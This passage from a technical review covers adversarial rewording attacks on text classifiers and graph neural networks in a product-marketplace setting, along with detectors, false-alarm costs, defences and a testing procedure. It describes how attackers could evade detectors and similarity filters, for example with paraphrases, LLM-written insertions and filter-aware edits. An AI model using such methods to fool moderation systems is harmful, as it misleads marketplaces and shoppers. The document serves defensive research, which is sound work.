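| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% |
| Rare words (Mozes and colleagues) | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
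| Density of embeddings (Yoo and colleagues) | 95.8% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 92.2% |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |

More fluent replacements made perplexity a much weaker detector. It caught 70% of TextFooler's attacks but only 31% of TF-adj's. RTD-Guard did not weaken in this way, and caught between 96% and 100% of the attacks in each of the twelve combinations of attack and dataset. These results are strong evidence that reworded text can be detected. Even if the edit leaves no visible trace in the text, the classifier's prediction can be unusually fragile.

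Such attacks are easy to catch for two reasons. First, many replacements fit badly. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, "fraud squad chief" became "hoax battalion leiter", which most readers would also notice. Second, the prediction often depends on a handful of altered words. One attack made a classifier label a sports article as science and technology news with a confidence of 0.63. Hiding the suspicious words restored the correct topic with a confidence of 0.98.

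A seller could avoid both. Paraphrasing the whole sentence leaves no small group of words for the detector to hide, and an attacker who knows the detector can look for an edit whose effect is spread across the text. Zhu and colleagues tested neither case. They excluded paraphrases because, they argued, such attacks rarely succeed and often change the meaning. They also excluded character noise because spell-checkers often filter it easily. Short texts could also be a problem. Hiding five tokens changes little in a 44-word article, the median length for AG News, but it removes more than half of the seller's sentence. On text that short, the classifier's confidence could shift for honest pages as well.

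### Detection rates for character and word edits

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compares characters and words more directly. Its detector ranks the words in a text by their influence on the prediction, hides the top 20 one at a time, and records how far the embedding moves. A small neural network then classifies the resulting pattern as normal or attacked. Hiding a word moved the embedding about twice as far in attacked texts as in normal ones (average cosine distances of 0.028 and 0.014). Hiding random words gave almost the same ratio, so the whole embedding of an attacked text seems to be less stable, not only the part that depends on the altered words.

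They compared GPS with TextShield, which classifies texts using several gradient-based measures, and with a detector that measures how sharply the classifier's loss rises around a text. The table gives each detector's accuracy, averaged over three datasets and two classifiers.

| Detector | DeepWordBug (characters) | TextFooler (synonyms) | BERT-Attack (words predicted from context) |
|---|---|---|---|
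| GPS | 92.9% | 89.4% | 83.2% |
| TextShield | 85.4% | 86.1% | 81.0% |
| Loss sharpness | 84.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |

GPS detected character noise best and contextual replacements worst, in line with the argument so far. The other two detectors did slightly better on synonyms than on character noise, and the sharpness detector detected BERT-Attack about as well as DeepWordBug. So character noise isn't easier for every method to detect. All three detectors measure how the model reacts to a text. Character noise seems to be easier to detect mainly because of quick checks of the text's surface, such as looking words up in a dictionary, which none of these detectors use.

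A detector trained on typing errors also transfers poorly to rewording. When Tuck and Verma trained GPS on DeepWordBug, its F1 score was 0.943 on the same attack but 0.649 on BERT-Attack. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Flagging every text would score 0.667 on a test set that is half attacks, as their training sets were. Training on BERT-Attack instead gave 0.844 on the same attack and 0.862 on DeepWordBug. Tuck and Verma attribute the difference to the strength of the attacks, with detectors transferring better from strong attacks to weak ones.

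GPS needs access to the classifier's internals and a supply of attacked texts for training, which is reasonable to require of a marketplace checking its own system. A more serious limitation is that Tuck and Verma, like Zhu and colleagues, didn't test paraphrases of whole sentences, so the table has no column for them.

### What false alarms cost

Honest sellers make typing errors too, but this hardly matters if the marketplace can correct "botlte" automatically. It can't correct "flask" because that is a valid word for the product. Once a detector flags a page for its wording, the marketplace can ignore the page or pass it to a person, the two responses that *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes. If the seller is honest, the first response excludes a legitimate page and the second wastes a reviewer's time.

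Let π be the share of pages that are attacks, t the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the share of honest pages that it flags. The share of alarms that are real attacks is then

π t / (π t + (1 − π) f)

Suppose a marketplace receives 100,000 new or edited pages a day, and 100 of them are attacks. RTD-Guard caught roughly 98% of attacks and flagged roughly 10% of honest pages. At those rates, a detector would raise 98 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be a real attack. At one minute per page, moderators would need 168 hours a day to check every flagged page.

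For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a hundredth of the rate at which most of these studies report their results. Detection rates could be much lower at that false-alarm rate, and we can't calculate them from the published figures. The same detector would be more useful where attacks are common. If a tenth of the pages in some product category were attacks, it would raise 9,800 correct alarms and 9,000 false ones, so reviewing them would be worth a moderator's time.

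False alarms arise because honest sellers also vary their wording. Two sellers of the same bottle will write different titles, and both may try several wordings to see which one sells better. Predictions are also fragile for honest pages whose category is unclear, so a detector that looks for fragility should flag these pages more often than others.

Attackers can target the detector too. *RedHerring Attack* describes a word-level attack on detectors that works without access to the model's internals. An attacker who could trigger false alarms at will could waste moderators' time or lead them to stop trusting the alarms.

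### Fluent text added to a page

An attacker can also leave the original words alone and insert new text. Unconstrained attacks that choose tokens by following gradients often produce nonsense, like the planted documents in the tests of search engines. *Semantic Stealth* (Roa, Mahbub and colleagues, 2024), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, points out that readers and perplexity filters can catch such text.

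One attack method uses a language model to write the inserted text, so that it will be grammatical and blend in with the original. It needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its gradients. With three open models (Neural Chat, Llama 2 and Mistral-Instruct), the method produced passages that changed the predictions of a DistilBERT classifier for film reviews.

Text written by a language model is probable under language models, so a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, would have difficulty detecting it. Inserting such text may even lower the perplexity of a badly written page.

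Fluent insertions can still be detected. In the engine-hose example at the start, a detector built for review-style passages caught the added text by checking for a particular kind of content rather than broken language. As with EMPRA's added sentences, the changed prediction may also be correct, since adding a sentence of praise to a hostile film review makes it less hostile.

### When an edit changes the correct answer

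A wording change is an attack only if it changes the prediction but not the correct answer. False descriptions, such as BadGraph's titles, therefore don't qualify. The marketplace could catch one only by comparing the page with the photograph or the product.

Rewording can change the correct answer for one task but not another. Changing "cold for a day" to "cold all day" doesn't affect the product's category, but it may affect whether the page is a good result for "24-hour flask", because some shoppers will take "all day" to mean until the evening. The same edit can therefore be an attack on a model that assigns categories and a relevant change for a model that ranks search results.

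Many published attacks fail this test. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two leading synonym attacks and found that the edits often changed the meaning, and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. They then asked people to judge edited texts and raised the attacks' similarity thresholds to match those judgements. The stricter thresholds better preserved meaning and grammar, but reduced the attack success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

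*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) also found that four common ways of generating replacement words all produced many words that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. The grammar checker that attacks use as a filter missed most wrong verb forms. In an example from Mozes and colleagues, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into one that was "impertinent" and "odoriferous". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, but a human reader might well judge the reworded review negative too.

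Herel (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, blames the similarity check, which usually relies on the Universal Sentence Encoder. According to Yoo and colleagues, TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of only 0.5 from this encoder. Such a number means little until someone has compared it with human ratings, as the comparison of encoders in the second section showed.

Direct human checks are less discouraging, but their results vary. *Double Perturbation* (2021) describes a method that searches for sentences similar to the test sentences where replacing one word with a synonym flips the prediction. When annotators judged the sentiment of these sentences before and after the swap, their answer stayed the same for 71%, compared with 85% for the original test sentences. The search therefore seems to favour places where the synonym fits poorly. If an attack flips 90% of predictions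 but only 71% of those edits preserve the answer, its real success rate is about 64%.

People also disagree about texts that nobody has altered. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) had two of its authors label 200 texts before and after an attack added grammatical errors. They gave the same answer about 88% of the time. Annotators of MNLI, one of the two datasets, normally agree about 92% of the time, so ordinary disagreement may account for much of the 12% of answers that differed.

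The results also depend on what people are asked. *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* (2022) tested synonym edits to questions about pictures. On average, 82% of crowdworkers thought the answer was unchanged, 10% thought it had changed, and 8% were unsure. The paper concludes that people don't detect the attack. But someone can notice an odd word and still think the answer is unchanged, so the result is evidence that the edits preserve meaning, but only weak evidence that they go unnoticed.

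Poor substitutes inflate attack success rates, because some of the "errors" are correct readings of a changed text. They also inflate detection rates, because detectors flag rare, ill-fitting words such as "odoriferous". Zhu and colleagues, like Tuck and Verma, counted every edit that fooled the classifier, without first asking people whether the meaning had stayed the same. Attacks limited to faithful, fluent rewordings would therefore succeed less often than reported, but they would probably also be detected less often. Such rewordings probably exist, since ordinary paraphrases changed many of FinBERT's labels in the experiment with financial news.

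## Defences in the text, the encoder and the downstream model

An edit flips a prediction when it moves the embedding across the decision boundary. The system's owner can defend against this by cleaning or rewriting the text before encoding it, training the encoder so that edits move the embedding less, or making the downstream model tolerate larger movements. In a graph, the owner can also limit which neighbours influence a prediction.

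### Cleaning and rewriting the text

Normalisation is the easiest defence to apply. If it restores the original spelling, the displacement is zero. However, it can damage legitimate pages, for example when a spell-checker "corrects" a brand name, and it can't reverse the substitution of a synonym such as "flask".

A marketplace could also have a language model restate every page in a standard style and encode only the restated version. This may stop an attack that depends on one exact wording, but much of the displacement may remain if the rewriter keeps "flask". The rewriter may also drop a model number or a "not", and even an accurate rewrite will preserve any false claim on the page.

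Instead of relying on a single rewritten version, the marketplace can average the classifier's score over k paraphrases p₁(t), …, p_k(t):

s̄(t) = (1/k) Σ s(φ(p_i(t)))

Suppose the seller's page scores 0.05, and the seller finds a wording that lowers the score by 0.063, to −0.013, which makes the prediction wrong. Paraphrasing undoes part of this carefully chosen change, so paraphrases score around 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the scores vary independently, the average of 16 paraphrases has a standard deviation of 0.04 / √16 = 0.01, so it is almost certainly positive and the prediction is correct again. If the paraphrases kept the whole harmful shift, averaging would only make the wrong answer more consistent.

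In the financial news experiment in the second section, a handful of paraphrases rarely flipped FinBERT's label. Harmful paraphrases therefore seem to be a minority, and averaging could offset them, but the experiment did not test this. An attacker with a copy of the paraphraser could also search for a wording whose paraphrases score badly on average, although each trial would then take k times as many encodings.

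The owner's work grows by the same factor. At 16 paraphrases per page, 100,000 new pages a day would require 1.6 million rewritten texts daily. A marketplace can paraphrase product pages in advance, but it would have to paraphrase search queries while shoppers wait.

### Training the encoder to ignore edits

Adversarial fine-tuning makes the attack part of the training. It looks for encoder parameters θ that minimise the average over the training texts of

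max ℓ( g(φ_θ(t′)), y ), taken over all t′ in S(t)

where S(t) is the set of allowed edits of t, y is the correct label, and ℓ measures the error. In each round, the software finds the most damaging edit it can, then adjusts the encoder to reduce the error on that edit. Training on paraphrase pairs needs no labels. It applies the contrastive objective from the first section to two wordings of the same text.

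Defences for recent encoders have had mixed results. LEAF made CLIP's text encoder more resistant to typing errors but left it sensitive to synonyms and paraphrases. Spreading a search model's vectors more evenly brought no consistent gain.

Fine-tuning the encoder without attacked texts seems to give little protection. Fan and colleagues tested their IMDGA attack on GLEM and GIANT, which fine-tune the encoder for use with a graph. On Citeseer, the attack succeeded on 94.6% and 93.7% of targets, compared with 94.9% for a GCN with Sentence-BERT embeddings. On Cora, the rates were 88.7% and 87.2%, compared with 92.2% for the GCN.

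An owner who changes the encoder must also recompute every stored embedding and usually retrain every downstream model, unless the new encoder reproduces the old vectors, as LEAF's does.

An encoder can also ignore too many edits. In the chain "cold", "cool", "lukewarm", "warm", "hot", each word could pass as a loose synonym of the next. If no single step may change the prediction for "keeps drinks cold", all five words must get the same label, and the classifier can't distinguish "cold" from "hot". If each step instead moves the embedding by at most 0.05, the two ends are at most 0.20 apart, and a linear boundary between them can't leave a margin of more than 0.10 on both sides.

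Negation creates the same problem with a single edit. Deleting "not" is as small a change as deleting "the", and an encoder trained to ignore missing small words may ignore both deletions. Many encoders already respond too weakly to negation, and this training can make that worse.

A remedy is to train on pairs that should stay apart as well as pairs that should stay together. For a text t, a paraphrase t⁺ and a similar text t⁻ with a different meaning, one could minimise

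‖φ(t) − φ(t⁺)‖² + max(0, c − ‖φ(t) − φ(t⁻)‖)²

where c is the smallest acceptable distance between different meanings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* takes a related approach. Someone still has to decide which pairs differ in meaning, and the answer can depend on the task, as it did for "cold for a day" and "cold all day".

### Margins and noise in training

Training can also aim for larger margins. For a linear classifier whose w has length 1, with y = 1 or y = −1 as the correct answer, the penalty

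max(0, c − y · s(h))

pushes each score past c instead of merely past zero. But no penalty can create room that the embeddings don't provide. If two pages from different categories lie 0.08 apart, they can't both have a margin above 0.04. The marketplace could send pages with small margins to a moderator. If 4% of 100,000 daily pages fell within the chosen band, checking them at one minute each would take 67 hours a day.

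Another approach is to add random noise during training so that the network learns not to depend on exact values. *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that NoisyGCN, a GCN trained this way, reached 72.3% accuracy on Citeseer at an attack budget of 5%, compared with 69.9% for GNNGuard, the link filter. At a 10% budget, the two were almost equal.

Training with noise helped much less against words chosen by an attacker. In the TextFooler test by Lei and colleagues, where attacker and defender both used MiniLM, NoisyGCN was only 0.5 to 2.5 points more accurate than a plain GCN on the three citation graphs. Random noise rarely pushes an input toward the decision boundary, so training with it does little to prepare the network for an edit that does.

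Under the same attack, RobustGCN, which uses variances to decide how much weight neighbours get, had an accuracy of 76.3% on Cora, compared with 57.3% for the plain GCN, and 68.3% on CiteSeer, compared with 50.8%. However, Lei and colleagues prepared the edits against the plain GCN, so an attacker who searched for edits against RobustGCN itself might do more damage.

Training on attacked graphs prepares a model for attacks more directly than training with random noise. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) tests attacks that add nodes. On its Citeseer leaderboard, adversarially trained networks took the first three places, followed by two networks with GNNGuard. The benchmark predates current text encoders, so its ranking may not hold for them.

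Language models that classify nodes directly can be trained with false texts as noise. While training SFT-neighbor, their fine-tuned Mistral-7B, Lei and colleagues replaced the texts of 10% of the well-connected nodes with texts from other classes. On WikiCS, this raised accuracy from 51.5% to 68.3% when the attacker replaced texts, but lowered it from 86.0% to 80.0% when the attacker changed links. Training with both false texts and false links gave 66.2% under text attacks and 82.1% under link attacks, so the trade-off between robustness to the two attacks remained.

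### A guarantee for listed synonyms

Unlike these defences, randomised smoothing can guarantee that an attack will not change a particular prediction, provided the attacker only substitutes words from fixed lists. The owner gives each word a list of acceptable words, including the word itself. To classify a text, the software creates many random versions, replacing each word with an equally likely choice from its list, and returns the label that the ordinary classifier assigns most often.

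Suppose an attacker changes some words of t to produce t′. For each changed word i, let o_i be the share of its list that also appears in the new word's list. Unchanged words have identical lists. The random versions of t and t′ therefore overlap to the extent Π o_i, the product over the changed words, and the probability of any label can change by at most

τ = 1 − Π o_i

If the correct label has probability p_y for the original text and its closest rival has p_r, the smoothed prediction can't change as long as

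p_y − p_r > 2τ

With two labels, this simplifies to p_y > 1/2 + τ. The argument uses no property of the encoder, so it holds regardless of how the encoder spreads its vectors or how large its displacements are.

In the example of the seller's bottle, the two labels are "kitchenware" and "sports equipment". Suppose 90% of random versions of the page get the correct label, "kitchenware", and the lists of any two interchangeable words share at least four of their five entries. The table gives the lowest possible share of "kitchenware" labels after an attack.

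| Words replaced | τ | Lowest share | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.20 | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 | 54% | Yes |
| 3 | 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49 | 41% | No |

A failed guarantee doesn't mean that an attack exists, only that the argument can't exclude one.

The owner has to estimate the 90% from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 random versions get the correct label, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the true share above 84% with 99.9% confidence. One replacement is still safe, but two could lower the share to 48%. If 9,000 of 10,000 versions get the correct label, the bound rises to 88%, which is enough to cover two replacements. The guarantee can therefore require thousands of encodings for a single page.

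It also covers only substitutions on the lists, so it does not cover the misspelling "botlte", an inserted sentence or the paraphrase "Drinks stay cold for 24 hours in this steel water bottle". In a graph, the calculation must also include word changes in every neighbouring text that influences the prediction.

A badly made list can make the system guarantee the wrong behaviour. If "hot" is on the list for "cold", the system may certify that its prediction stays the same when the meaning is reversed. Longer lists cover more attacks but make the random versions less faithful to the page, which can lower accuracy on pages that have not been attacked.

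### Why a link filter inherits the encoder's weakness

GNNGuard (2020) protects a graph neural network by giving little or no weight to links between dissimilar nodes. The version Lei and colleagues tested ignores links between nodes whose cosine similarity falls below a threshold. The defence relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be similar, because false links usually join dissimilar nodes. The original paper reports that defended networks are about as accurate as undefended ones when the graph is not attacked.

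The filter can be very effective against added nodes. *Intruding with Words* (2024), which introduced the WTGIA attack, reports attacks on Cora with bag-of-words features. The most damaging one lowered a plain GCN's accuracy from 86.5% to 23.8%, but the accuracy of a network with GNNGuard fell only from 84.7% to 71.1%.

Lei and colleagues show that the filter performs differently when the text is false. The table gives accuracy with RoBERTa embeddings before an attack, after an attacker changed 20% of the links, and after an attacker replaced 40% of the test texts.

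| Graph | GCN: none / links / texts | GNNGuard: none / links / texts |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.8% / 73.3% / 81.1% | 83.6% / 83.6% / 51.9% |
| CiteSeer | 75.6% / 62.7% / 59.1% | 74.0% / 74.0% / 38.8% |
| PubMed | 88.8% / 82.9% / 80.1% | 90.2% / 90.1% / 65.7% |
| WikiCS | 84.9% / 31.5% / 73.3% | 83.0% / 83.0% / 47.1% |

GNNGuard had the third-best average rank of 14 models against changed links, but the worst of 13 against replaced texts. On Cora, it kept 62% of its original accuracy when 40% of the texts were replaced, so it appears to have misclassified nearly every paper whose text was replaced.

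GNNGuard filters links using the same embeddings that the attacker can change. Suppose the bottle's embedding has a cosine of 0.6 with each of its three neighbours, and the filter removes links below 0.5. If a false text lowers all three cosines to 0.2, the filter removes every true link. The prediction for the bottle then depends entirely on the false text, because no neighbours remain to dilute it. A subtler rewording can remove a link by lowering its cosine from 0.52 to 0.49. An attacker can also add a harmful link if the text at its other end is similar enough to pass the filter.

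Word edits caused the same problem in the TextFooler test with MiniLM. GNNGuard was less accurate than the plain GCN on Cora (49.6%) and CiteSeer (46.1%), but about three points more accurate on PubMed.

Fan and colleagues' IMDGA succeeded on 98.1% of its targets against GNNGuard on Citeseer with Sentence-BERT embeddings, and on 97.9% with BERT. It succeeded slightly less often against a plain GCN, at 94.9% and 95.6%. IMDGA also removes links, which GNNGuard cannot restore because it can only discard links. When Fan and colleagues left out link removal, the success rate on Citeseer fell to about 62%, but they didn't run that test with GNNGuard, so the 98% is a result for text and links combined. IMDGA's attacker can also query the system under attack, and so can adapt to the filter's effects without knowing how it works.

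Lei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and changed only links above a chosen similarity limit. The attack hurt GNNGuard most when this limit was close to GNNGuard's threshold, because lower limits allowed links that the filter would remove and higher limits left too few harmful links to choose from. On Cora and WikiCS, attacks designed for GNNGuard tended to work less well against other defences.

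Guardual, by Lei and colleagues, aims to improve the filter by using a low threshold during training and a higher one afterwards. On the Amazon photo graph, it raised accuracy under the link attack from 63.0% to 73.8%, but lowered accuracy without an attack from 83.1% to 79.8%. The plain GCN reached 86.5% on the same graph without an attack.

### Detecting false text before predicting

SFT-auto, also by Lei and colleagues, tries to decide which part of the input to trust. It fine-tunes one language model on three kinds of example:

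- Normal nodes with their neighbours.
- Nodes with a text from another class, for which the correct answer is "text_attacked".
- Nodes without any text of their own, which the model must classify from their neighbours.

If the model flags a text, the system discards it and uses the same model to classify the node from its neighbours alone. A separate check flags a node's links if its embedding has a cosine similarity below 0.5 with those of at least half of its neighbours. The system then keeps the node's text and removes the suspicious links. Training uses at most 1.3 times as many examples as SFT-neighbor, and each flagged text requires a second run of the model.

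The table compares SFT-neighbor with SFT-auto. In each pair, SFT-neighbor comes first.

| Graph | No attack | Links changed | Texts replaced | GCN, texts replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.3% → 83.3% | 82.4% → 82.6% | 75.7% → 76.8% | 81.1% |
| CiteSeer | 76.2% → 74.6% | 71.5% → 74.2% | 43.8% → 65.4% | 59.1% |
| PubMed | 95.1% → 94.7% | 94.7% → 92.3% | 72.3% → 77.9% | 80.1% |
| WikiCS | 87.8% → 86.4% | 86.0% → 84.1% | 51.5% → 77.8% | 73.3% |
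| History | 86.8% → 86.1% | 86.0% → 85.5% | 64.8% → 73.6% | 78.7% |

SFT-auto greatly improves accuracy on false texts for CiteSeer and WikiCS and loses little accuracy when links change. On Cora, however, it lowers accuracy by five points when there is no attack and raises it by only about one point against false texts. The plain GCN takes much less compute to run and does better against false texts on Cora, PubMed and History. SFT-auto's advantage over the GCN is its resistance to changed links. On WikiCS, it reached 84.1% under that attack, compared with 31.5% for the GCN.

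The test also favours the detector, because the attack swapped in texts from the wrong class, which is what the detector had learned to recognise. When the seller changes "bottle" to "flask", the text still fits its class, so the detector has no mismatch to find. The attacker also didn't know about SFT-auto. Lei and colleagues tested better-informed attackers, but those tests covered the similarity filter and the choice of encoder, not SFT-auto. An attacker who knew about SFT-auto could look for texts that change the prediction without triggering the flag.

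The language model seems essential to the detection step. When Lei and colleagues replaced it with a GCN, detection of false texts was 6 to 17 times worse.

### Purified graphs and federated training

Purification cleans a graph before the network uses it. Ma, Wang and Yan propose a version based on language-model embeddings, because the embeddings alone leave many predictions vulnerable to changed links. In one of their tests on Cora, the Nettack attack made five changes to the links of each target node. A GCN's accuracy on those nodes fell by 32% with shallow features, 30% with LLaMA embeddings and 21% with TAPE, relative to its accuracy without an attack.

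They report that purification substantially improved robustness and in some cases raised accuracy above its level on the original graph. The gain in accuracy is plausible because real graphs also contain unhelpful links, such as one between a bottle and a birthday card that were bought together. But the attackers in their study didn't know which model they faced, so the result is little evidence of robustness against attackers who write texts to mislead the purifier. A purifier that relies on embeddings may well share GNNGuard's weakness when the attacker changes texts and links together.

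In federated training, several organisations train a shared model by each training on its own records and sending only model updates, so no one can inspect all the texts. *Towards Robust Text-Attributed Federated Graph Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for this setting called STRUM. Each participant trains on attacked examples, and the step that combines their updates takes robustness into account.

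Shi and colleagues tested STRUM on five datasets against their own attack, GTAE, and report that STRUM consistently improved robustness. GTAE changes links and adjusts text embeddings. A real seller must find words that produce the adjusted embedding, so resistance to GTAE doesn't necessarily mean resistance to reworded pages. Edits designed to get past STRUM would be a harder test.

### Testing a system before relying on it

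An owner can find out which of these defences is worth its cost by testing the complete system, including any spell-checker, paraphraser or filter. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Decide what the attacker can see and change. A seller may have a copy of the encoder and control one page, while a saboteur may control hundreds of pages.
2. Collect typing errors, look-alike letters, synonyms, whole-sentence paraphrases and inserted sentences. Add edits that should change the answer, such as a deleted "not", to catch an encoder that ignores too much. For a graph, include new nodes, changed links, and text and link changes together.
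3. Ask people to label the original and edited texts in mixed order, without telling them which is which. They should answer the question that the system answers, since an edit may matter for search but not for categories.
4. Measure the attack success rate on chosen targets, and accuracy on all inputs with and without the attack. Report short texts and items with few links separately, because averages can hide them. Record the added computing time and the number of honest pages that the defence rejects.
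5. Run the same test on a system with TF-IDF features and the same kind of downstream model. Prepare new edits for each system, because edits made for one encoder often fail on another.
6. Repeat the search against the defended system, and let the attacker use everything a real one could learn about the defence. If the defence averages over paraphrases, the attacker should optimise that average. If it filters links by similarity, the attacker should know the threshold.

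The human labels can change the measured success rate. Suppose an attack edits 400 correctly classified pages and changes 120 predictions, for an apparent success rate of 30%. The labellers find that 60 of the edits changed the correct answer, including 30 of the 120 that changed the prediction. Excluding those 60 edits leaves 90 successful attacks out of 340, or 26%. On the 30 excluded pages where the prediction stayed the same, the system was wrong because it should have responded to the edit.

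The number of pages tested also matters. If an attack fails on all of 300 randomly chosen pages, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That bound applies only to the attack the owner ran, so a stronger search would need a new test.
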